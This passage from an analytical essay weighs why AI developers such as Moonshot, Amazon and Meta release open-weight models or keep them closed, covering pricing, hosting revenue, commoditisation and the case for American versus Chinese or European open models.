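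Kimi K3.1 Pro is a difficult case for Ball's explanation because Moonshot published the weights of a model good enough to charge for. Willison reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The model scored 55 on the October index, behind only Opus 5.5's 58 in his comparison.

Ball could reply that price isn't Moonshot's only obstacle. Many American and European companies won't send their data to servers run by a Chinese company, so Moonshot can't sell them access at any price. They may still use the model on their own machines or through an American host. If the host owes Moonshot a share of its revenue, Moonshot earns money from customers it couldn't reach directly.

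A second motive is to make a rival's product cheap, which benefits companies that profit from something used alongside AI models. Lambert says in *Podcast #21* (2026) that Nvidia and Amazon are both trying to turn models into a commodity, and notes that Amazon has its own chips. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs a model, so each capable open model gives it more potential customers.

Companies can also earn money by hosting the models they publish. Amazon "can give away the model and still make money running it" (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). It charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs $1.60 on Ergo and $4.00 on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

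Anyone may download Ergo's weights and run them elsewhere, but competitors don't have the chips that Amazon builds together with its models. Amazon says a version called Ergo Turbo can produce up to 2,200 tokens per second on its newest system, more than five times the speed on its existing chips. Amazon also rents out other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so it earns money whichever model its customers prefer.

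Developers without a large cloud business have to rely on licences for hosting income. Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, says revenue-sharing licences are becoming more common. Lambert wants to know whether they work for the companies that use them, because that will decide whether they last.

### Which explanations fit Meta

In the Llama years, Zuckerberg himself gave making models cheap as a reason to release them openly. Ball's explanation also fits that period, because Meta sold no access to its models and was usually behind its competitors. The hosting income explanation doesn't fit, since most hosts could sell access to Llama without paying Meta.

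However, Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed even though the company was behind, and did the same with version 1.1, which a Chinese open model matched. Ball's explanation fits this only if the ability to charge matters more than the distance from the frontier. Meta found that it could charge for a model that wasn't the best if the price was low.

Muse Wonder changed less than its timing suggests, because Meta had stopped releasing its best model openly six months earlier. It did raise the value of what Meta was protecting.

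Ball's reasoning fits the October release if it is applied to a single model rather than to Meta as a whole. Meta had just caught up with the frontier, but it could no longer charge much for Muse Spark 1.2.

A desire to attract developers and earn hosting income could also explain the release, since Meta had lost users since Llama 4 and the licence has terms for larger hosts. A desire to push down rivals' prices explains the release less well, because Meta can do that with a closed budget model such as Muse Ember.

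If Meta builds the cloud business that Siegler expects, its position will be more like Amazon's. It could then earn money by running a model that it had also published, so it would lose less revenue by opening a stronger one. Meta still might not open a model like Wonder. Ergo was about six months behind the frontier when Amazon published it, so Amazon has not yet shown that it would give away a model that could compete with the best.

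Moonshot's open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro puts pressure on Meta's choice to keep Wonder closed. Anyone could download Kimi 23 days after Meta launched Muse Wonder Full, and it had scored only one point lower on the index. The ordinary Muse Wonder costs twice as much as Moonshot's model. Some customers will pay extra for an American supplier or for Meta's tools, but if many customers switch, Meta will have less income to protect by keeping Wonder closed.

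### The argument for American open models

Part of Wang's case for publishing Muse Spark Open was that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that those models should be American.

The first half is a forecast, and it's plausible if most work doesn't need the best model. But token use on open models could grow enormously while most of the money still goes to closed ones.

Companies that build on Chinese open models depend on a continued supply of better ones. Moonshot could stop publishing weights, or the U.S. or Chinese government could restrict the trade. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division, told Fried that there is a gap for a capable open model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization". According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive has told investors that customers worry about depending on China in the long term.

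These worries may be justified, though they also help Meta and Amazon sell their models, as Zuckerberg's critics said of his August essay. A model's developer chooses what it learns, and a buyer who has only the weights can't easily find a bias or a hidden behaviour in 2.8 trillion numbers. Buyers therefore have a reason to care who trained a model even when nobody can withdraw it, and for non-American buyers this applies to American models too.

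In Turin, eight days before Wang spoke, Alibaba's chairman made a different argument for open models. Constantin reports him saying that open source is Europe's only route to independence. A European company that downloads a model doesn't need to trust an American or Chinese supplier to keep the service running, so on this view a model's openness matters more than its developer's nationality.

European companies, which Meta's Llama 4 licence excluded, have some reason to agree. But renting an open model doesn't make them independent. KIberblick reports that Amazon offers Ergo from its EU regions only with global routing, so Amazon may process a customer's data anywhere in the world. A company that needs its data to stay in Europe has to run the weights on hardware there, and Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

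But downloading a model gives a company control over only that version. European companies would still depend on Alibaba or Meta for the next one, and Alibaba kept its own Qwen3-Max closed. Open source is also not the "only" route, since models could be trained in Europe. The French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October with a score of 38 on the index, a point below Muse Spark Open, according to Lambert. Amazon had listed it among open-weight models by December. If Mistral keeps pace, Europe will have its own supplier of models about as good as Meta's open tier.

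### Whether a trailing American model is enough

Wang wants the world to use American open models, but Chinese companies publish better ones. Some buyers can't use Chinese models because of their own or their customers' rules, and for them Muse Spark Open was a large improvement. Others have work that several open models can do equally well, so they will care more about price, speed and support than about a few points on an index.

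A trailing model is less likely to win over people who need the most capable open model, such as researchers, companies with difficult agentic work and developers who want the best starting point for further training. Buyers in countries with no objection to Chinese technology also have little reason to accept a weaker model. TechNode reports that Huawei has prepared its own chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot can offer these buyers a complete alternative to American technology.

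Price doesn't clearly favour the American models either. Mousicos (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*, writes that Chinese developers have stayed competitive mostly by charging less. Ergo is now cheaper per token than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon measured its cost per software task at $1.41, compared with $1.58 for Kimi. A saving of about 10 per cent may not persuade a customer whose hardest jobs only the Chinese model can finish.

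Meta could have done more for Wang's aim by publishing Muse Wonder Full in October. The model scored ten points above the best open model of that week, so American developers would have had a clear lead in open models. That lead would have shrunk to one point when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, leaving American and Chinese open models roughly level. Instead, by Raschka's measure, the leading Chinese open model was about three months ahead in December.

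American open models improved that autumn without Meta publishing anything else. Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, and Lambert describes it as the top American open model until Ergo. Muse Spark Open had therefore held that position for three weeks. Several American companies now publish strong models, so businesses that want to avoid Chinese ones no longer need Meta's. But none of these companies has published a model that matches Moonshot's, and Meta sells its own model of about that quality only as a closed product.
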